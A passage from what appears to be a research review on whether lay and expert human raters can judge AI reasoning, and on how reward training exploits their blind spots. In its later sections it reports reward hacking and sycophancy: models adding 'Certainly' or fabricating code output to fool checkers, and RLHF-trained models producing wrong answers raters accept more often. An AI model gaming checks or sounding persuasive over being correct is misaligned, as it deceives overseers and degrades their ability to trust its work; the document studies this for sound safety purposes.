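Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults then looked for these behaviours in a sample of the replies. The experts agreed that a reply sided with the user in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters noticed 18 of them (60%). The lay majority caught 86% of the instances of comforting, but also reported comfort in 41% of the cases where both experts had found none.

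The lay raters gave the friend-style and therapist-style replies nearly the same marks for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who collected only these marks would have no reason to suspect that one style sided with users more than the other.

The 60% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 30 instances, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts also found this behaviour hard to judge, and their scores for it agreed at only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average lay score agreed with the average expert score at 0.41. Averaging removes noise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they make the gap between lay people and experts look smaller. Siding with a user can also be right, for instance when someone has treated them unfairly. The lay raters missed something the experts noticed, but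 that doesn't mean they approved a bad reply.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three AI models read 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other offered support. They answered 21 questions about the quality of the support. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which has the same reference points as alpha but gives partial credit for near misses. Median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results support 0.33.) Median agreement between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60.

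Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and sometimes contradicted them outright. In one dataset, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations where the experts judged the supporter dismissive. No two experts disagreed in this way. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this brushed the problem off as something everyone goes through, while one crowdworker marked it as validating the person's emotions.

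### A consistent crowd can be wrong

When no one knows the right verdict, developers often check whether raters agree with one another. If five people independently give the same score, they may have picked up on something real about the output, but it could be something other than what the developer asked about.

The clearest illustration is SummEval, a dataset that Fabbri and colleagues released in 2021. It contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles by 16 AI systems. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Summaries are only an analogy for reasoning, because they don't have to establish a conclusion step by step and a rater can check them against the article. But SummEval is useful here because it is one of the few datasets that keep the two groups'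 scores separate.

In a later reanalysis, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that each crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, depending on the criterion. The panel's average scores were reliable by conventional standards, but they correlated with the experts' average scores at only 0.006 to 0.072, so they were almost no help in predicting how the experts rated a summary.

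Careless clicking can't explain this, because random scores would not correlate with one another. Narayanan also checked whether the crowd had given each summary one overall mark, but the crowd's overall scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.068. Summary length didn't explain the crowd's scores either.

The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores. The system that wrote the summary accounted for about 1%, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. The crowd's pattern could arise if, for example, five raters all gave higher scores to summaries of stories they found interesting. They would agree with one another quite well, but their scores would be useless for deciding which system writes better summaries. Narayanan does not identify the actual cause.

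Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found that the crowd barely distinguished between the four criteria. The average alpha between ratings on different criteria was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. On consistency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35. Finding consistency errors doesn't always take expertise. For example, in one summary Paul Merson comes on as a substitute in a football match, but in the article the substitute was Andros Townsend, whom Merson had mocked on Twitter.

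The experts could still be wrong. They worked in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second, which probably made them agree more. But whether a summary contradicts its article is largely a matter of fact, so two sets of scores that are almost unrelated can't both be good measures of it, even though both look reliable when judged by internal agreement. The experts' scores are probably the better measure, since they at least distinguish between 16 systems that presumably differ in quality.

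The same limitation applies to panels that check reasoning, such as LSR-Ben's three raters per solution. If most readers miss an unstated assumption in a proof, adding more readers will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

### Why the verdicts differ

Lay raters might lack knowledge that the task requires, read differently from experts, or judge by different criteria. All three explanations can be true at once, but it matters which is most important, because a developer would respond to the first by hiring experts, to the second by training raters, and to the third by deciding what it wants raters to judge.

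These studies offer little evidence that lay people lacked the knowledge they needed, mainly because most of the material did not require much. The debate arguments were about everyday topics, and the experts who scored them specialised in argumentation, not in the topics. The summary raters could consult the article, and the students knew enough arithmetic to refute Proof 6. Knowledge can still matter, because someone who doesn't know the right dose of a drug can't spot a wrong one by reading more carefully. Lay raters would probably do worse on specialised medical or legal reasoning than they did in these studies.

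The best direct evidence, at least for proofs, is for a difference in how experts and lay people read. The mathematicians and students took about the same time, but the mathematicians made more of the eye movements that would help them check whether one line followed from another. Knowledge may still play a part, since an experienced mathematician may have a better sense of which lines look suspicious. But people can learn some of the habit without first becoming experts. Inglis and Alcock point to a 1994 experiment in which school students who explained a biology text to themselves learned significantly more than students who read it twice.

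Different criteria probably explain more of the gap between experts and crowdworkers in emotional support. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions, while experts judged what the message expressed. They can't rule out a difference in effort. But if they are right about intentions, the crowdworkers interpreted the same question differently rather than missing something the experts noticed.

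In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users also chose different criteria for judging AI outputs on specialised tasks. The experts' criteria drew more on knowledge of the subject. The lay users concentrated on what they needed to know and how they wanted to see it, often asking for formatting or visuals that would make the output easier to read. The two groups could therefore read the same answer carefully and still score it differently.

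For SummEval, it is unclear why the crowd and the experts scored differently. The crowd tended to score all four criteria alike, which suggests that they were not applying the criteria as the experts understood them, but the two groups also followed different procedures. None of these studies varied knowledge, reading and criteria separately, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

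### Where lay judgement holds up

Lay raters did best when the quality they were judging was visible in the text. They recognised abusive arguments and, with ten ratings per argument, gave a reasonable picture of overall quality. In one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, crowdworkers with an hour's training agreed with the experts at 0.70 on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, while pairs of experts agreed with each other at only 0.35 to 0.56. The crowdworkers agreed with the experts less, at 0.51, on whether a reply explored the other person's experience, where pairs of experts agreed at 0.74 to 0.84.

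Lay raters may sometimes see something that experts miss. One of the datasets included ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six measures, such as whether a reply made them feel understood, crowd ratings matched theirs better than expert ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd's and support-seekers' scores may match only because both groups rated generously. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that ordinary people are better than experts at predicting how a message will feel to another ordinary person.

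One can make a similar case for asking lay people whether they understand an explanation. An expert who already knows why a conclusion follows can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, while a newcomer may get stuck there. Such a gap is a serious fault in an explanation meant for the public, and a newcomer is well placed to find it. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, and these studies did not test whether lay ratings of clarity predict what readers learn. A developer could check raters' understanding by having them use the explanation to answer a new question, instead of only asking whether it was clear.

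It would also make sense to record this judgement separately from an expert's verdict on whether the reasoning is sound. If a developer averages the two, an explanation that is clear but wrong can get the same score as one that is correct but hard to follow.

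## Why fluent but flawed arguments win approval

A rater asked whether an argument is sound may partly judge something easier, such as whether the writer sounds knowledgeable. Checking each step takes effort and sometimes knowledge of the subject, while anyone can notice tone, length and vocabulary at a glance. Researchers have tested several of these surface cues, either by changing the cue while keeping the argument the same or by measuring the argument's quality separately.

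### Irrelevant science and mathematics

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view to consider what someone else might know. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added remark that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The remark links the mistake to a part of the brain but doesn't explain why people make it.

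The team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Novices and students rated bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was included. The neuroscience appealed more to the students than to the novices, so a little training in the field may have made them easier to impress.

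Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a version of the experiment online with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. The added neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, while experts rated bad explanations lower when they included it. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among lay people.

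Expertise did less to help people recognise a bad explanation. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and the gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some experienced academics gave 2 or 3 points to an explanation that only restated the result, so a rater who has learned to ignore irrelevant brain scans can evidently still miss a circular argument. This weakness may not be general, because an earlier study that Väth and colleagues discuss found a much wider gap among experts, with 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones.

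Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked lay people to choose between a good and a bad explanation of the same finding, or to call them equal. People picked the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned neuroscience, but only 51.7% of the time when just the bad one did. Undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. In another experiment, plain references to "brain scans" raised ratings as much as technical terms such as "parietal lobe". Removing jargon from a model's answers would therefore probably not remove the effect.

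Mathematics can have a similar effect. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

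| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the added equation (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The gains in the last two rows are statistically significant, and the other two are not. The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the people whose field was closest to the research were among those impressed by the equation, while people from more distant fields were not. Experience reading research didn't help either. The equation impressed people who had read over 100 reports at least as much as people who had read 10 to 100.

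Eriksson did not test anyone's mathematical skill, so something else about a scientific education could explain the difference. Most likely, people resist technical padding when they know the borrowed technique, regardless of how well they know the topic. If so, a developer who hires a sociologist to rate sociological arguments may still get unreliable ratings of any argument that contains statistics.

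### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to change the tone of AI answers. One instruction told the model to respond with authority, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", another told it to sound cautious and uncertain, and two more asked for simple or complex language. The models, which are now old, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of these themselves.

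| Instruction to the model | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found nearly the most. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd caught only about one in eleven of the errors in those answers. The researchers checked about 60 outputs per style, so their percentages are rough, and a difference like 20.3% versus 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is too large to dismiss as chance.

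The instruction also changed the content of the models' answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model using the uncertain style wrote that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. Uncertain answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which is why the researchers' own count matters.

The researchers had no special training in the subjects of the answers, so this study did not test expertise. Their main advantage over the crowdworkers was probably the care they took. Crowdworkers were paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error, using Wikipedia or Google to verify facts. Many may have relied on tone because they had no time for anything else.

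Later studies have looked at confidence that a chatbot states explicitly. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their confidence in their own answers rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%, so they became more overconfident.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment with 5,151 people. Labels, percentages and wording that expressed confidence slightly changed how people saw a chatbot's answer. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct, but a rater may never learn that. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. In interviews for the same project, one user took high confidence to mean that the AI had already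 "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Neither of these studies compared experts with lay people.

### Length and polish

Explanations with added neuroscience are usually longer than those without, so length alone might have impressed the 2008 participants. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues separated the effects of length and neuroscience. They padded some explanations with psychological wording that added nothing and cut the neuroscience versions to match the short ones. They collected ratings from 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers.

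Long explanations received an average rating of 0.34, and short ones 0.12. Including neuroscience had almost the same effect (0.34 with it, 0.11 without), and the two effects were independent. Quality mattered more, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, a difference of 0.71 points. If the effects simply add up, length and neuroscience together would raise a rating by about 0.45 points. A long circular argument that included neuroscience would then still be rated lower on average than a short, good one without it, but by only about 0.26 points.

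The experiment included no experts. General education didn't seem to protect people from being swayed by length. Half of the online workers reported an advanced degree, yet the group responded to length in much the same way as the undergraduates. When Hosking and colleagues studied AI answers, raters preferred longer ones only until repetition became a problem. The longer answers may have contained more useful information, so this preference wasn't necessarily a mistake.

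An explanation can also seem complete without being correct. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists earlier findings that people prefer explanations with more causes or with an added empty label for the thing being explained. Someone who asks why a drug makes people sleepy may feel better informed when told it has a "sedative property", although this only restates the fact.

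In a 2023 study cited by Hosking and colleagues, Kabir and others found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, which Kabir's team attributed to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on padding, because people preferred the human answers most of the time and the study didn't vary the style while keeping the code the same. The overall figures also don't show whether better programmers were less impressed.

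### Who seems to have written it

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as claiming that something must be right because it is traditional. Participants saw one of four labels (human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance) or no label. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, regardless of the label.

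Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, with an average of 3.84. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, but 3.35 when labelled as human-written and 3.37 when labelled as human-written with AI assistance. The human labels reduced the gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. People who saw these labels were no less confident in their ratings, but they spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

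People were more lenient towards a supposed human author, but the label "AI" did not make them noticeably harsher than no label at all. A rater who knows that a model wrote every answer should therefore avoid this bias, but the bias could distort a comparison between a model's argument and a person's. Such a large effect from a few words needs replication, especially in material longer than a news comment.

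Nahar and colleagues gave participants a short introduction to fallacies but did not compare them with experts. Training might help only a little, since even expert annotators often disagreed about the fallacies in the collection the comments came from. The labels had little effect on the ratings that three AI models gave the same comments, although AI graders can also overrate polished proofs.

### Conclusions the rater already believes

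In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. People may accept "All mammals breathe air, and dogs breathe air, so dogs are mammals" without much thought. If we replace dogs with parrots, the argument has the same form, but the false conclusion makes the error obvious.

This matters for process feedback because a rater often knows or suspects the answer before reading the reasoning. PRM800K's raters saw the correct final answer, which may have made them less suspicious of a bad step in a solution that ended correctly, though OpenAI did not test this.

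People's existing beliefs may also affect how much technical material appeals to them. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that people gave higher ratings to studies with neuroscience only when the conclusions confirmed what they already believed. Weisberg and colleagues caution that the experiment lacked a control condition without neuroscience, so it shows little about the effect of neuroscience in general.

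The equivalent fault in a chatbot is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional-support replies, lay raters often failed to notice it. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and others (2023), who found that models trained on approval can give up truthfulness to gain approval.

This evidence doesn't show whether expertise reduces belief bias. Experts' beliefs about their subject are more often true, so an expert who relies on them will reach the right verdict more often. But experts may be more attached to a favourite theory and accept a weak argument for it.

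### When an explanation helps

Fluent explanations can help people as well as mislead them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people made better decisions with them than without them on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten hard questions each, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other three groups each had an additional kind of help.

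| Help alongside the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points over its answers alone. About 16 of these points came from students following the AI's right answers more often, and about 8 from students answering correctly more often when the AI was wrong. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, students should have caught its errors less often. A written argument for a wrong answer probably gave them something to check against the text of the question, and sometimes they found the mistake.

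Even so, students with the AI's explanations failed to reach the right answer in more than half the cases where the AI was wrong. Each group had only 20 students and the same four wrong AI answers, so the result could depend on those particular explanations. Cohen and colleagues also paid the students for each correct answer, and a hurried rater may lack that reason to check. The study did not include experts.

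The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In a study of 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation increased the students' confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In a second study, with 100 students, those who read AI-written explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong AI answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities instead. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

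Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while readers have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This is only one possible reason, since the two tasks also used different AI models, but it would fit with the other experiments. Explanations seem most useful when readers can compare their claims with evidence in front of them, and most dangerous when readers have to take those claims on trust.

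### Why fluency becomes less informative

Fluency can be a reasonable guide to the quality of an argument. A person who writes a clear, well-organised proof has usually understood it, and someone who is careless with words may also be careless with logic. Writing well about a difficult subject takes time and knowledge, so good style used to be fairly hard to fake. Style can also be some guide to quality in AI text. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors than those in simple language, although crowdworkers reported nearly the same number of errors in both.

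A cue such as fluency is useful to the extent that it is more common in sound arguments than in flawed ones. If 40 of 50 sound arguments and 20 of 50 flawed ones are fluent, a rater who approves every fluent argument will approve 60, of which two-thirds are sound. If a model then rewrites all 100 in fluent prose without correcting anything, the same rater will approve them all, and only half will be sound.

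One sentence of hidden instructions was enough to make the models' answers sound authoritative, though it gave the models no new knowledge. A model trained on raters' approval may learn to sound this way without being instructed to, because a confident tone can earn reward whether or not the argument is sound.

When questions are hard, people can agree with an AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When participants saw an AI's answer with no explanation or sources, they agreed with it 67.2% of the time if it was right and 78.2% if it was wrong. They were also more confident when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the hard questions, on which the wrong answers seemed more plausible, and don't expect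 it to hold generally. But developers also tend to seek human judgement on hard questions, where a rater's sense of what sounds right is least reliable.

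## What training does with raters' mistakes

When a rater approves a flawed solution, training makes the model more likely to write others like it. This may do little harm if raters' mistakes are random, because sound solutions still earn more reward on average, but it can do a lot of harm if the model learns which flaws raters tend to miss.

### From flawed steps to flawed solutions

Suppose a solution has n steps and a rater endorses it only if every step seems sound. The rater misses a flawed step with probability m and wrongly flags a sound step with probability f. If mistakes on different steps are independent, a sound solution passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A solution with one flawed step passes with probability m(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹, because the rater must miss the flaw and accept all the other steps.

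The table applies these formulas to ten-step solutions, half of them sound and half with a single flaw. In the last row, an answer key replaces the rater, and flawed solutions reach the right answer by luck 10% of the time.

| Judge | Sound solutions endorsed | Flawed solutions endorsed | Share of endorsed solutions that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with m = 0.5, f = 0.05 | 59.9% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
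| Rater with m = 0.2, f = 0.02 | 81.7% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Answer key, 10% lucky | 100% | 10% | 9.1% |

All of these rates are assumptions. A miss rate of 0.5 is plausible, since the first-year students in Inglis and Alcock's study accepted 52% of the clearly flawed proofs, though that figure is for whole proofs. The 10% for lucky answers may be too low. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on combining the two kinds of feedback, reports that 26% of one small mathematics model's right-answer solutions contained flawed reasoning, as judged by the AI model Claude. The example above would match that figure if 36% of flawed solutions, rather than 10%, reached the right answer. The answer key would then do better than the first rater but worse than the second.

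When half the solutions are flawed, the last column simplifies to m/(m + 1 − f). The number of steps cancels out, and the result depends mostly on the miss rate. False alarms have more effect on how many sound solutions raters reject. The first rater rejects 40% of sound ten-step solutions and would reject 92% of sound 50-step solutions. A model trained on these verdicts could earn more reward by writing fewer steps, even if the argument needed more.

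Real error rates for step labels are hard to find. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. This figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so it can't be used directly in the formulas.

### Selection favours the flaws that raters miss

An average miss rate can combine very different rates for different kinds of flaws. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious and raters miss 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and raters miss 90%. The average miss rate is still 50%. Out of 100 flawed solutions, raters would pass 5 with obvious flaws and 45 with subtle ones, ignoring false alarms, which affect both kinds equally.

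If the developer then trains the model to write solutions like the endorsed ones, nine out of ten of its remaining flaws will be subtle. The average miss rate rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The raters are as careful as before, but the remaining flaws are harder to find. A second round of training raises the average miss rate to 0.89.

Training should also make flaws less common, since raters reject flawed solutions more often than sound ones. The next table shows how much less common they become if the false-alarm rate is 0.05 and each new model exactly reproduces the mix of solutions that raters endorsed in the previous round.

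| Flawed share of endorsed solutions | Raters miss every flaw 50% of the time | Raters miss half the flaws 10% of the time and half 90% |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| After round 2 | 21.7% | 31.2% |
| After round 3 | 12.7% | 29.9% |

In the second case, progress nearly stops after the first round. A developer who measured the raters only once, before training, would see the same miss rate in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. Real reinforcement learning doesn't copy endorsed solutions this neatly, and a model may start producing kinds of flaw that were rare at first, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

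A flawed solution can even be more likely to earn a reward than a sound one. This happens when raters miss the flaw more often than they accept a sound step. If they wrongly object to sound steps at a rate of 0.05, the miss rate has to exceed 0.95. This could plausibly happen with a smooth argument that skips the difficult part, if raters object to it less often than to a correct but awkward step.

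Selecting solutions without training the model has a similar limit. A developer could keep asking the model for new solutions until a rater approves one. With the first rater in the example, 34.5% of the approved solutions would be flawed, however many attempts the developer allowed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work that found such a limit in programming, which no amount of computing removes because weak tests accept some wrong programs.

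Selection can also help a developer, as when OpenAI showed PRM800K's raters the wrong-answer solutions that its reward model rated most highly. In a smaller simulation, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. But the method needs an answer key. Without one, a developer can find the solutions that raters like most but can't tell which are flawed.

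### Adding more raters

A panel of three that decides by majority passes a flaw if at least two members miss it. If each member misses the flaw with probability m, independently of the others, the panel passes it with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m). When m is 20%, the panel passes the flaw about 10% of the time, so it does much better than one rater. It does worse than one rater when m is 90%, because it then passes the flaw 97% of the time.

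When raters miss obvious flaws 10% of the time and equally common subtle flaws 90% of the time, a majority vote of three raters leaves the average miss rate at 50%. But almost all the flaws that get through are now subtle, so one round of selection raises the average miss rate to 95%, compared with 82% without voting. Voting does reduce false alarms, from 5% of sound steps to less than 1%. A developer could instead reject a solution whenever any of the three raters objects. This would lower the miss rate for subtle flaws from 90% to 73%, but only 21% of sound ten-step solutions would be accepted.

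Real raters don't make independent mistakes. If the same confident tone misleads all three raters, the second and third votes add little. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied inconsistent raters in two datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people's ratings are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If their errors had been random and evenly balanced, removing them should have changed fewer verdicts. However, the raters were judging harm, and people disagree more about harm than about algebra.

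Models can also exploit a vote. *ScalePRM* (2025) had a model write 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded it for agreeing with the most common answer. At first this worked about as well as using the answer key. After 150 training steps, performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The voters here were copies of one model, which is an extreme case of shared error.

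### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Youden's index, the difference between a sound solution's chance of passing and a flawed one's, roughly measures how much a model can learn from a judge's verdicts. For the judges in the first table, it is 0.28, 0.65 and 0.90. Gupta and Joshi explain that, in theory, if errors are random, a model learns at a speed proportional to this index, learns nothing when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. So if the first rater's errors were random, they would slow training but wouldn't necessarily produce a worse model.

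Experiments broadly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on simple Python problems and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed the results for all attempts at a problem together 20% of the time, the model's final score was within 1 percentage point of normal. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. The researchers also drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so the errors didn't persist as a rater's blind spots do.

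When the team replaced the tests with AI judges, whose errors aren't random, the best score fell from 0.900 with correct test results to 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one. The smaller judge was also less accurate overall, and each judge was used in only one training run, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of systematic errors.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of checker errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and building particular errors into the checker. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. Wrongly accepting answers could do lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python".

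According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" one. With the "Certainly" checker, the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start. With the "python" checker, it learned to write something that looked like code and then made up the output. The damage was much greater when the behaviour that earned undeserved approval replaced the reasoning. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, so the starting error rate was a poor predictor of the damage.

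Some false approvals do almost no harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak programming tests inflated the model's reward during training by 8 points, but the model's accuracy on other problems barely changed. In Egashira's experiments, the model did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the model produces it at least occasionally and earns noticeably more reward when it does.

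Human raters probably make both random and systematic mistakes. Misreading a minus sign when tired is a fairly random error, but a preference for long or confident answers is systematic, so a model can learn to satisfy it. None of these experiments used human verdicts, so they can't show how much of raters' error a model would learn to exploit.

### Label errors are hard to see

Raters may not notice when their own verdicts have been reversed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, a standard task in collecting data for reward models. For four of each person's 20 choices, the next page showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it and asked for a reason. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called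 Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu argues that raters construct many of their preferences on the spot instead of reporting settled opinions. But 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some described them in a questionnaire afterwards. These participants may have taken the swaps for a computer glitch and let them pass. The 91% also doesn't measure the error rate of ordinary labels, since developers don't normally swap people's choices. But it suggests that a written reason is weak evidence of why someone chose an answer. A reason for a step label is more useful, because a reviewer can check whether the error it describes is there.

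Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 published comparisons after reversing some labels at random. With 10% reversed, a smaller reward model agreed with held-out labels only 0.9 percentage points less often, a drop a developer could easily overlook. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank faster, and halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. A larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

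Reversing 30% of the labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from the smaller reward model from 0.16 to 0.29. Random mistakes by raters can therefore become a systematic bias in the reward model, which a model trained on its scores can then exploit.

The developer may not notice the damage from the reward model's own scores. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, the labels as a whole held no information, and the picks were no better than random. The reward model still scored its picks higher as the number of candidates grew.

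### Raters' error rates before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on imperfect approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

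For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, all native English speakers experienced in this kind of reading. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in that time. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The team had trained 45 candidates for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or, on the reading task, simply agreed with the model. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

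None of these people rated outputs for training. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model using a reward model based on earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another using one based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which came from before training and which from after.

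| Task and reward | Raters' overall error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They tried just as hard as before, using the full three minutes for reading both before and after training and spending slightly longer on programs after it.

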